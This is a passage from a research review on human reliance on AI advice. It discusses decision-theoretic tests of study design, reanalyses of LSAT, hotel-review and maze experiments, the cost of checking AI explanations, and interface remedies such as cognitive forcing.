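Once participants have enough information, researchers can ask where they went wrong. Suppose that late flights are rare, as in the right-hand column of the table, that participants know this, and that the AI predicts "late". The chance that the flight is late is 31%, so under the original payoff rule they should book it. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss, any of which could lead someone to turn it down:

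- Prior loss comes from starting with the wrong beliefs. The person assumes that half of all flights are late, despite having read that only 10% are.
- Receiver loss comes from failing to take in what is on the screen. The person misreads a chart or overlooks a figure.
- Updating loss comes from combining the information wrongly. The person knows both the base rate and the AI's accuracy, but ignores the base rate and arrives at 80%.
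- Optimization loss comes from choosing badly given one's beliefs. The person correctly arrives at 31%, but is tired and clicks the wrong button.

Participants may also have misunderstood the task, for example by thinking that only late flights cost money. Any test for one of the four losses therefore also tests whether they understood the instructions.

All of these errors can lead to the same booking, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart, such as people's beliefs before and after the advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected both in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means how the AI's answers are related to the truth. Their 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their estimate. Half were told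 that the AI was right 76% of the time overall, 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. The others were told nothing about its accuracy.

When asked afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average, and the uninformed group estimated it at 67%. Giving people a number therefore does not ensure that they adopt it, so prior loss can persist even with good instructions.

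Both groups also revised their estimates in similar ways. By the stated figures, an "over 21" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 83 to 30, or about 2.8, so someone who starts at 45% should move to about 69% if their errors are unrelated to the AI's. People who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 points. Those who started at 10% or less moved from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, whereas the same calculation gives about 7%.

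These gaps look like updating loss, but the second has another possible cause. First estimates were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so someone who knew that their own certainty was often misplaced had good reason to revise their estimate substantially. The error would then lie in the first estimate, not the revision. The uninformed group can't be compared in this way without guessing what they believed about the AI. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no unique Bayesian answer when people don't know how the advice is produced.

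People can also carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studied 240 people doing three tasks each. Those who ended one task rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher began the next rating it 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as irrational, because a rational person would have started afresh. By the information test, it is irrational only if participants knew that the AI's accuracy on one task was no guide to its accuracy on the next.

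### How often published studies pass

Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which they sampled from a survey of work published mainly between 2018 and 2021. Seven of these dealt with matters that have no right answer, such as whether a decision seemed fair. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information to find the best response in at least one condition, and 7 did so in every condition. Another 25 gave insufficient information, and the remaining 4 reported too little to tell.

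Only 7 of the 39 studies judged decisions by the scoring rule they had given participants. The coding table in an earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), lists just four studies as meeting both requirements in full. One of those four paid participants a flat fee, which by the paper's own reasoning cannot match a rule that scores accuracy. Some studies misinformed participants by quoting the AI's general accuracy and then showing them cases on which it did better or worse.

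In this coding, Bansal and colleagues' experiment passes the information test but not the scoring test, and the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues fails both. This weakens the meal experiment less than it might seem, because a participant who could see in the photograph that the AI had missed the main source of carbohydrates could reject its answer without knowing its accuracy. Missing base rates matter most when people cannot check the answer themselves.

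The sample is now several years old, but flat pay remains common. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies published up to 2023. Of the 88 that described participants' pay, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. The 2026 experiments on used cars and on income and student predictions also paid fixed amounts (£2.50 and $5) and scored people on accuracy.

The used-car experiment shows why a conclusion about bias depends on what participants were told. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's overall advice along with separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came from listings where the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was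 right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, and they conclude that people treated agreement as proof. But when two kinds of evidence agree, the conclusion they support is usually more likely to be right. Participants got no feedback, so they could learn that this wasn't true here only if someone told them. If no one did, giving weight to agreement was a reasonable inference.

In the income and student experiment, Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every case, so participants could learn how good the AI was. But each person had only 20 scored cases after 6 practice ones. An AI that is right 70% of the time has more than a one in five chance of getting 12 or fewer of 20 random cases right. So some participants will have had good reason to think the AI was hardly better than guessing, and others to think it was excellent.

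### Objections to the test

Hullman and colleagues argue that if researchers don't tell participants how often flights are late, they are also testing whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data, even though anyone who has flown has some idea of the rate. In AI experiments, those beliefs often won't match, because researchers choose cases on which the AI makes many mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so experience with a better system would have misled people.

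The paper's solution is to ask people for their own answers first and make those answers part of the decision problem, as Guo and colleagues do when they reduce the task to a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. The objection is strongest for experts who judge similar cases in their daily work. But most studies have used novices, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance.

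Jessica Hullman (2024), in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, calls it a mistake to withhold base rates for the sake of realism, as some researchers do because real users rarely know them. People's goals and beliefs in an experiment differ from those they have in life, where they may be booking a flight to get to an important event, and withholding information doesn't change that. Each participant fills the gap in their own way, and there is no reason to think the resulting mixture resembles real behavior.

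Researchers can still study what people do when they aren't told how accurate the AI is, as long as they describe the behavior without judging whether it is biased. If real users accept wrong advice because nobody gives them this information, that is a reason to provide it, but it doesn't show that they reason badly.

However, telling participants everything doesn't fix a badly chosen task. In another example from the paper, participants see election forecasts and decide whether to vote, but their votes don't affect the simulated result. If voting costs money and the researchers explain all this, nobody who understands the instructions should vote, so the study will measure only whether participants understood them.

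The test also relies on expected utility theory, which holds that a rational person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. Philosophers and economists dispute the theory. Hullman and colleagues reply that they use it as a standard of comparison, not a description of how people think, and that anyone who prefers another standard should justify it as rigorously. The dispute hardly matters for most experiments on AI advice. When every right answer earns the same amount and every wrong one loses the same amount, the answer more likely to be right offers a better chance of the same prize, so it is the rational choice even under theories that differ on how much risk to take.

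A study that fails the test can still show cause and effect. If the researchers assigned people to groups at random, they can say explanations made people accept more wrong predictions about flights. If the group with explanations also lost more money, they can say the explanations did harm in that setting, and a company could reasonably remove them. They can't say the participants were biased, because someone reasoning perfectly from the same instructions might have accepted the same predictions.

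## Setting published experiments against the ideal decision-maker

Most published experiments did not give participants enough information for a low score to show bad reasoning. Researchers can still compare participants' decisions with the ideal decision-maker's to see how many points participants lost, and whether they followed the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues did this for three experiments in 2024, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman did it for two in 2025.

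### The law-test questions

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations increased blind trust in the AI. Guo and colleagues tested this on the LSAT part of that experiment. Participants saw the AI's advice from the start, so there was no record of what each person would have answered alone. Guo and colleagues instead used the answers people gave to the same questions without help. They compared the group that saw only the AI's answer and confidence with the three groups that also saw explanations.

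All four groups scored above the rational baseline, meaning they did better than if they had always or never followed the AI. But they closed only a small part of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. They also followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues suspected. This excess lowered their scores only slightly, because the best possible score at their reliance level was very close to the benchmark. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, meaning that people followed the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

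A simplified example shows how this can happen. People and the AI each got about two-thirds of the LSAT questions right. Suppose each answers 600 of 900 questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 400, only the AI on 200, only the person on 200, and neither on 100. Someone who always knew which to trust would score 800, while someone who always followed the same one would score 600.

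Suppose a person follows the AI on 55% of the 400 answers where either the person or the AI is right, but not both. The ideal level is 50%, so they follow it slightly too often. The best score at 55% is 780, which makes the reliance loss 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1. If they choose the cases at random, they score 600, and their discrimination loss is 0.9. They would still score 600 if they cut their reliance to exactly 50% but kept choosing at random.

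Warning such a person to trust the AI less would therefore not help. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people recognize when the AI tends to be right, whereas most explanations only describe how it reached its answer.

The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain, however, because the main analysis used the upper limit of the benchmark, estimated from the same data as the participants' scores. Every participant answered the same 20 questions, and the AI gave one fixed answer to each. The ideal decision-maker at this upper limit therefore knows which questions the AI gets wrong, while participants could find that out only by solving them.

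Discrimination loss was still the larger of the two losses when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the lower limit, which groups similar questions. But they seem to have tested their groups by splitting individual answers at random. If so, the same 20 questions appeared in both halves, and the researchers could not tell from the test whether the ideal rule would work on new questions. The finding that excess reliance caused little loss is therefore more certain than any estimate of how much people could have gained by making better choices.

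The analysis also counts each right answer as one point, whereas participants earned $0.30 per right answer plus $1, $2 or $3 for reaching 30%, 50% or 85% accuracy. Always copying the AI gave 13 right answers out of 20, and the top bonus required 17, so anyone aiming for it had to overrule the AI at least four times. The top bonus was therefore a reason to follow the AI less often than the ideal decision-maker in the analysis, but participants followed it more often. The bonuses can't explain that difference, though they may explain some cases where people wrongly overruled the AI.

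People may find it easier to judge how good an AI is overall than to spot its individual errors. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants got feedback after every case and followed the AI more often on the income task, where it was more accurate, than on the student task. The two tasks differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that people adjusted to the AI's record.

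The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, tested whether people do better when they answer before seeing the AI's advice. Participants read profiles of defendants and predicted whether police would arrest them again. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

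### Hotel reviews, where the AI was far better

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that online workers had written, a task at which people have almost no skill. A simple program that weighs the words in a review was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every right answer.

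| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Lai and Tan found that highlighted words helped people about as much as a statement of the AI's accuracy did. Guo and colleagues found that someone who always followed the AI would have scored higher than every group, and higher even than the best score possible at each group's reliance level. An ideal decision-maker would have scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed the AI, so it would have gained little from people's own answers.

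A nearly ideal policy here therefore has an overreliance rate of 100%, meaning it accepts all of the AI's wrong answers. Lai and Tan's published figures imply that people who saw highlighted words accepted about 79% of the AI's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. These people would have scored higher by trusting the AI more, though a researcher who looked only at the second figure might conclude that they trusted it too much.

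Most participants could not have known this, because Lai and Tan did not tell them how accurate the AI was. Those who did know scored about 12 points below the AI. A rational person in that group would have overruled the AI only when very sure of their own reading, so the group's results are better evidence of a mistake, namely following the AI too little. They may not have realized, though, that people reading the reviews unaided do no better than chance.

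In the reanalysis, the group that knew the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as the group with highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see when the AI was likely to do better than they would. But the figure is the same for every review, so it can't show which of the AI's answers are wrong. It may instead have made people overrule the AI only when they had a strong reason.

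### What the random highlights show

Guo, Ustun and Hullman used the hotel reviews and the two sentiment tasks from Bansal and colleagues to estimate how much each kind of explanation changed people's accuracy, compared with seeing the AI's answer without an explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
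| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Hotel reviews | Random highlights | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | Between 0.00 and +0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | Between −0.02 and 0.00 |

Lai and Tan made the random highlights by marking as many words as in the real explanations but choosing the words by chance. These highlights contained no information about whether a review was fake or whether the AI was right, yet they improved accuracy by 0.07, which was most of the gain from real highlights.

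The highlights raised people's scores by making them agree with the AI more often. People followed the AI on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones, both significantly more often than people who saw only the AI's answer. As in the used-car experiment, agreeing more helped because the AI was more accurate than they were.

We can work out how large this effect should be. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares AI advice with another way of combining human and AI judgments, divides the right answers of people with an AI adviser into three groups:

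- Both the person and the AI were right.
- The person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person rejected its advice.
- The person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person accepted its advice.

Suppose an explanation makes people accept right and wrong advice more often by the same amount when they disagree with the AI. They gain answers in the third group and lose answers in the second. The size of each change depends on how often only the AI is right and how often only the person is right. Subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between their overall accuracies, because the cases where both are right cancel out. So:

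change in accuracy = rise in acceptance × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

The formula holds however much the AI's errors overlap with people's. On the hotel reviews, the AI was about 36 points more accurate than people alone, so a 20-point rise in acceptance would add about 7 points, which matches the effect of the random highlights. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%, so the same rise would add less than half a point. So if people responded to explanations the same way in both experiments, only the hotel-review study would have shown a benefit.

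Someone who can correctly classify 90% of the beer reviews alone would lose 1.2 points from the same rise in acceptance, even if they had a good reason to accept more advice, such as long experience with explained systems that were more accurate than they were. A change in score therefore does not show whether people reasoned well or were biased.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the difference between the tasks to the information in the explanations. On the hotel reviews, people without explanations improved on guessing by only about a fifth as much as the ideal decision-maker could have. The similar reviews and the real highlights both contained information missing from people's own decisions. On the sentiment tasks, most of the explanations added almost nothing that people's decisions did not already reflect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that researchers could have predicted that explanations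 would not help on those tasks if they had run this analysis first.

This account can't explain the random highlights, which contained no information about the reviews. The estimates behind it are also rough. The published data left out the explanations participants saw with the hotel reviews, so the team generated new ones by the same method. They also grouped similar reviews to estimate the ideal score, whereas participants read each review in full. The changes in accuracy in the table don't depend on either step, because they come from comparing groups of real participants.

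Participants' response to random highlights is weaker evidence for the shortcut reading than it looks, because they did not know the highlights were random and had little idea what gives a fake review away. Real clues could look arbitrary too. One participant noticed in a practice example that the word "my" was common in a fake review. Without knowing how accurate the AI was, participants could reasonably have taken highlighted words as a weak sign that its makers had built it carefully. They also followed the AI significantly more with real highlights than with random ones, so the content had some influence.

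Another of Lai and Tan's tests gives clearer evidence of poor reasoning. They told some participants, falsely, that the AI was only about 50% accurate. On a yes-or-no question, that is no better than a coin toss, so these participants had no reason to follow the AI. Yet they scored significantly higher than people who saw no accuracy figure. Apparently, just seeing a figure made them trust the AI more, which raised their scores because the AI was really right 87% of the time. The benefit disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times".

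### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. People would therefore have scored higher on average by always following the better of the two, which is close to the comparison with the rational baseline.

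The average covers two opposite patterns. When the AI was better than people, combining the two lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone, as with the hotel reviews. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Following the AI more often regardless of the case could only have pulled their bird scores down towards 73%, so to reach 90% they must have been good at choosing when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI's answer. The experimenters also sometimes told participants how accurate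 the AI was on that type of case, which is the kind of information Guo and colleagues recommend.

Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to matters such as how people and AI divide the work.

Explanations can matter even if their average effect is near zero. Such an average is compatible with a real gain on hotel reviews and none on sentiment, and the formula above predicts that added agreement will help or hurt depending on whether the person or the AI is better. The analysis also compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these differed in their tasks and AI systems too. It doesn't include an ideal decision-maker, so it can't separate the two kinds of loss.

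*Beyond AI advice* comes closer to separating them. Its model distinguishes people who take too little advice from people who can't tell right advice from wrong. The researchers applied it to several datasets and found that the reasons advice fell short varied by dataset. This agrees with the contrast between the LSAT questions and the hotel reviews, and suggests that neither is typical of AI advice in general.

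Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI, extracts their results and updates the averages. By October 2026 it had covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The team checked only samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors in the data may remain.

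This time, people with AI help improved more over people alone when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because they examined many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ in other ways. They also report the link only for the comparison with people working alone. In decision tasks, the AI alone did significantly better than people alone, so explanations could have produced this improvement just by making people agree with the AI more often, as the random highlights did.

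## Counting what it costs to check an explanation

An ideal decision-maker uses every detail of a case without effort, but real people have to spend time checking. Skipping a check is not a mistake when the possible benefit doesn't justify the time. So before we call people biased for accepting a wrong answer they could have checked, we need to know whether the check was worth doing.

### When a check pays

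A check is worth doing when:

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × gain from correcting it > cost of the check

The AI in the earlier example is right 80% of the time. When its explanation looks sound, the chance that its answer is wrong falls to 14.3%. Suppose a careful check takes one minute and finds half of the errors, the person's time is worth $15 an hour, and a right answer earns $0.30, the basic bonus on Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions.

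0.143 × 0.5 × $0.30 = about $0.02, against a cost of $0.25

Checking the answer would mean spending 25 cents to gain about 2 cents, so the person should accept it unchecked. If a right answer earned $6, the same check would gain about 43 cents, so they should do it. Their overreliance rate would then fall from 100% to 50%, although they would be reasoning equally well in both cases.

The check breaks even when a right answer is worth $3.50. If a right answer is worth $0.30, the check is worthwhile only if it takes about five seconds or less. Spillner and colleagues' participants often spent less time than that on the AI's advice, which would be about right for a reward of that size.

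Answers whose explanations look unsound are wrong half of the time, so checking them is worthwhile once a right answer is worth more than $1. When a right answer is worth between $1 and $3.50, the best policy is to glance at every explanation and check an answer only if its explanation looks unsound.

The rule slightly overstates the value of checking. A check can also lead someone to reject a right answer, and in this example there are six right answers with sound-looking explanations for every wrong one. A check that finds half of the errors but also rejects one right answer in twelve gains nothing, even if it takes no effort. When there are several options, someone who finds an error also still has to choose among the rest.

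Counting effort also changes the benchmark. In the 100-case example, the ideal decision-maker scored 8 points more than someone who always followed the AI, by recognizing each kind of case. At $0.30 a point, that is worth 2.4 cents a case, or just under six seconds of time at $15 an hour. Anyone who needs longer than that to recognize a case does better by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues would still count the lower score as a reliance loss, because their benchmark does not subtract the cost of effort.

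### The older dispute about complacency

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators had a similar debate long before explained AI advice. They call an operator complacent for monitoring an automatic system too little. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that this charge makes sense only if the operator's monitoring is compared with an optimal rate. An operator with many instruments should check a reliable one only occasionally, and will sometimes miss a failure even when monitoring as well as possible. Moray and Inagaki add, in a passage quoted in the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

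*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Each look at the automated system also takes the most attention away from other tasks in those situations.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal monitoring rate for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they were complacent. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the checking rule, more reliable advice needs less checking. Whether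 an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on how the researcher models the task.

### Five experiments with mazes

If people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the value of being right, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or being right becomes more valuable. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* with 731 people who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze.

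A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored in pilot studies. It usually explained its suggestion with a route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could catch the error. Participants practiced with feedback, then took the test without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was. They earned $4 for about 20 minutes, with no bonus in the first three experiments.

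Vasconcelos and colleagues report estimates from a statistical model instead of acceptance rates. The estimates seem to be on a logarithmic scale, and the odds given here are converted from them on that assumption.

The first experiment gave 340 participants mazes of different difficulty. Half solved easy mazes (10 squares by 10) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the other half solved only hard ones (50 by 50). Without a drawn route, people accepted wrong exits much more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The route made no clear difference in easy mazes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted, because people could solve those quickly by themselves. The researchers had also expected the route to reduce acceptance of wrong exits in medium mazes, but found no clear reduction. In hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the route as with it,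 and people who saw the route chose the right exit more often.

The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave another 170 people the route as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) and compared them with the 170 people from the first experiment who had seen it drawn. In both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times as high with written directions. The researchers detected no difference between people with written directions and people with no explanation. This is evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut reading, in which any reasons at all make people accept more advice. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had recruited all the groups together.

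The third experiment made errors as obvious as possible. Sixteen people saw routes that stopped at the wall the AI had crossed, and fifteen saw routes that turned blue after that wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong exit. Designers could rarely copy this design, because a system that can color the illegal part of its route already has the information to reject its own answer. The result shows that people reject answers they know are wrong, which supporters of both readings would expect.

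In the fourth experiment, 114 people each solved hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. Half of the participants saw the drawn route, which again greatly reduced acceptance of wrong exits.

The checking rule roughly indicates what people should have done here. Suppose they expected one suggestion in five to be wrong, as in practice, and that tracing the route would reveal every error. Someone who found an error and guessed among the other three exits would be right a third of the time. At 50 cents per maze, tracing the route is then worth 0.2 × 1/3 × $0.50, or about 3 cents, which is ten seconds' pay at the study's rate of $12 an hour. At 1 cent per maze, it is worth a fifth of a second's pay.

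People interested only in money should therefore have checked quickly for 50 cents and not at all for 1 cent. Participants' behavior changed in that direction, but money was not their only motive. Those who saw blue routes rejected every wrong exit even without a bonus, and some participants enjoyed the mazes.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and also seeing an explanation for fewer credits. The lower payment went up or down after each choice until the two options were about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for written directions. Those 19 credits were worth about 2 cents, or just under six seconds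 of work at $12 an hour.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that people solving mazes respond to the effort and value of checking. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier registered two similar studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia. They stopped both early because there did not seem to be a large effect. They suggest that five paragraphs were still too easy, since at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming or searching the text. They also suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results, and if they can always reclassify a task as too easy, no result will count against the theory.

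### Whether explanations must let people verify the answer

The drawn route fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, because tracing a way through a large maze is much faster than finding one. They compare this to NP-complete problems, which have no known fast method for solving them but whose solutions are quick to check. One example is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match.

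Fok and Weld support their view with 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In the other 24, explanations did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not outperform both in 21 of them. They did in the remaining three, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

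Explanations that only show what influenced the AI rarely save work. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so the error goes unnoticed. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and someone who notices the bad reason has to solve the problem from scratch.

The same explanation can be easy to check for one question and useless for another. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of a maze's three exits is closest. They predict that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would help, but that drawing only the route to the AI's chosen exit would not, because the person would still have to find the other two.

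If checking is easy, even a poor AI can help. In another of their examples, an AI sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. They would also classify 10% fewer pictures themselves, so they would save time overall if each check took less than a tenth as long as classifying a picture.

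Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider this view too narrow and reply that verifiability matters only to the extent that the explanation itself reveals the truth. They divide an explanation's potential into what an ideal agent could gain from the explanation alone and what more the agent could gain by also seeing the case.

Their figures show that an explanation can be informative without being useful. On the Amazon book reviews, an ideal agent could have achieved about half of the possible gain using only the explanation of the AI's top answer. But that explanation barely raised people's accuracy, presumably because they could already tell from the review whether the writer liked the book.

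Each side is right about a different part of the checking rule. A verifiable explanation makes a check easier and more likely to find an error. Information about where an AI tends to fail changes the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, which helps people choose what to check. Fok and Weld mention photographers who leave the exposure to the camera but take over in snow, where automatic settings often fail. They can do this without an explanation of each setting. Fok and Weld's claim is therefore more convincing for explanations of single answers than for information about the AI in general. The random highlights on hotel reviews are consistent with their claim, because people who saw them still did not outperform the AI.

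### Whether counting effort excuses everything

An obvious objection is that the inference reading can never be wrong, because we can justify any failure to check by supposing that the person found checking unpleasant enough.

A dislike of effort can't explain everything, however, because always following the AI takes no effort. In Lai and Tan's experiment, even people who knew how accurate the AI was did more work and scored lower than someone who copied every answer would have.

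We can also calculate how a person must have weighed effort against accuracy and ask whether that is believable. Suppose a doctor whose time is worth $150 an hour skips a one-minute check that would find half of the errors, when the chance of error is 14.3%. The doctor is acting as if correcting a wrong diagnosis were worth less than $35, a figure hardly anyone would defend. The doctor may still be judging accurately what the check is worth to them, since the doctor does the checking and the patient gets most of the benefit. In that case the problem is the doctor's incentives, which a lesson in reasoning would not fix.

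The best test is to change something and see whether people respond. In the table, the inference reading also assumes that people weigh the effort of checking. The shortcut reading is the simple version, in which people respond only to the fact that the AI gave reasons.

| What researchers change | Prediction from the inference reading | Prediction from the shortcut reading | Has anyone run it? |
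|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy | Explanations add less to acceptance once people know the accuracy | Explanations add as much as before | Partly. Marusich and colleagues' participants followed the AI more on the task where it was more accurate, but the tasks also differed in other ways |
| How diagnostic the explanations are | People who learn that explanations look equally sound for right and wrong answers stop using them to judge answers | People keep giving explained answers the same credit | Partly. Lai and Tan compared real highlights with random ones, but participants did not know that any were random |
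| The stakes | People who can check accept fewer wrong answers when being right is worth more | Acceptance stays the same | Yes. Vasconcelos and colleagues found fewer wrong answers accepted at 50 cents than at 1 cent |
| The cost of checking | Explanations reduce acceptance of wrong answers only when they make checking much cheaper | Any explanation raises acceptance | Yes. Vasconcelos and colleagues found a reduction with drawn routes in hard mazes, but not with written directions |

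The results on stakes and effort favor the inference reading over the simple shortcut reading, but a more careful version of the shortcut reading also fits them. Buçinca and colleagues already assume that people avoid effort, and someone who normally relies on a quick cue may think harder for 50 cents. Their forced-thinking designs don't separate the two readings either, because making people wait also means they no longer save time by accepting an answer at once.

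Changing how diagnostic the explanations are would be a better test. Suppose one group uses the AI from the earlier example, whose explanations look sound for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and another group uses the same AI with explanations that look sound for 90% of both. In the first group, someone who is 70% accurate alone and disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question should switch to its answer only if the explanation looks sound. In the second group, they should always switch, because the AI is more likely to be right than they are, however its explanation looks.

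A person who reasons well would therefore follow the AI more often when its explanations are useless, and would stop treating an unsound explanation as a warning. Someone who reacts only to the presence of reasons would treat both systems alike. Participants would need to know the figures, and would learn them only slowly from practice. Fifty practice cases would contain about ten wrong answers. About six of these would have sound-looking explanations in one group, and about nine in the other. Researchers should therefore tell participants the figures and check that they understood them.

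## Choosing an interface when either view may be right

Designers usually have to choose an interface before they know why its users accept explained advice. If users accept advice because it comes with an explanation, without examining the reasons given, the interface can interrupt them by asking for their own answer first or delaying the advice, or it can leave out the explanation.

If people treat an explanation as evidence, interruptions mostly waste their time, and the designer should make the explanation deserve the weight they give it. The interface can show how accurate the AI is on this kind of case, present arguments for both sides when the AI is unsure, and withhold explanations that look equally sound whether the answer is right or wrong. If people don't check the answer because checking takes more effort than it is worth, the designer should make checking easier.

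Sun similarly divides the remedies researchers have tried into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. A few designs should help whichever view is right, so a designer who is unsure should try those first.

### Interrupting people

The practice of forcing people to think before they decide comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring doctors to name another possible diagnosis before accepting one. It also warns that too much interruption can add mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust.

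The forced-thinking designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested on meal photographs cut acceptance of wrong advice but did not raise overall accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting chatbot users from manipulation, cites another experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forced-thinking designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This fits poorly with the shortcut reading, under which forced thinking is the remedy for exactly those people.

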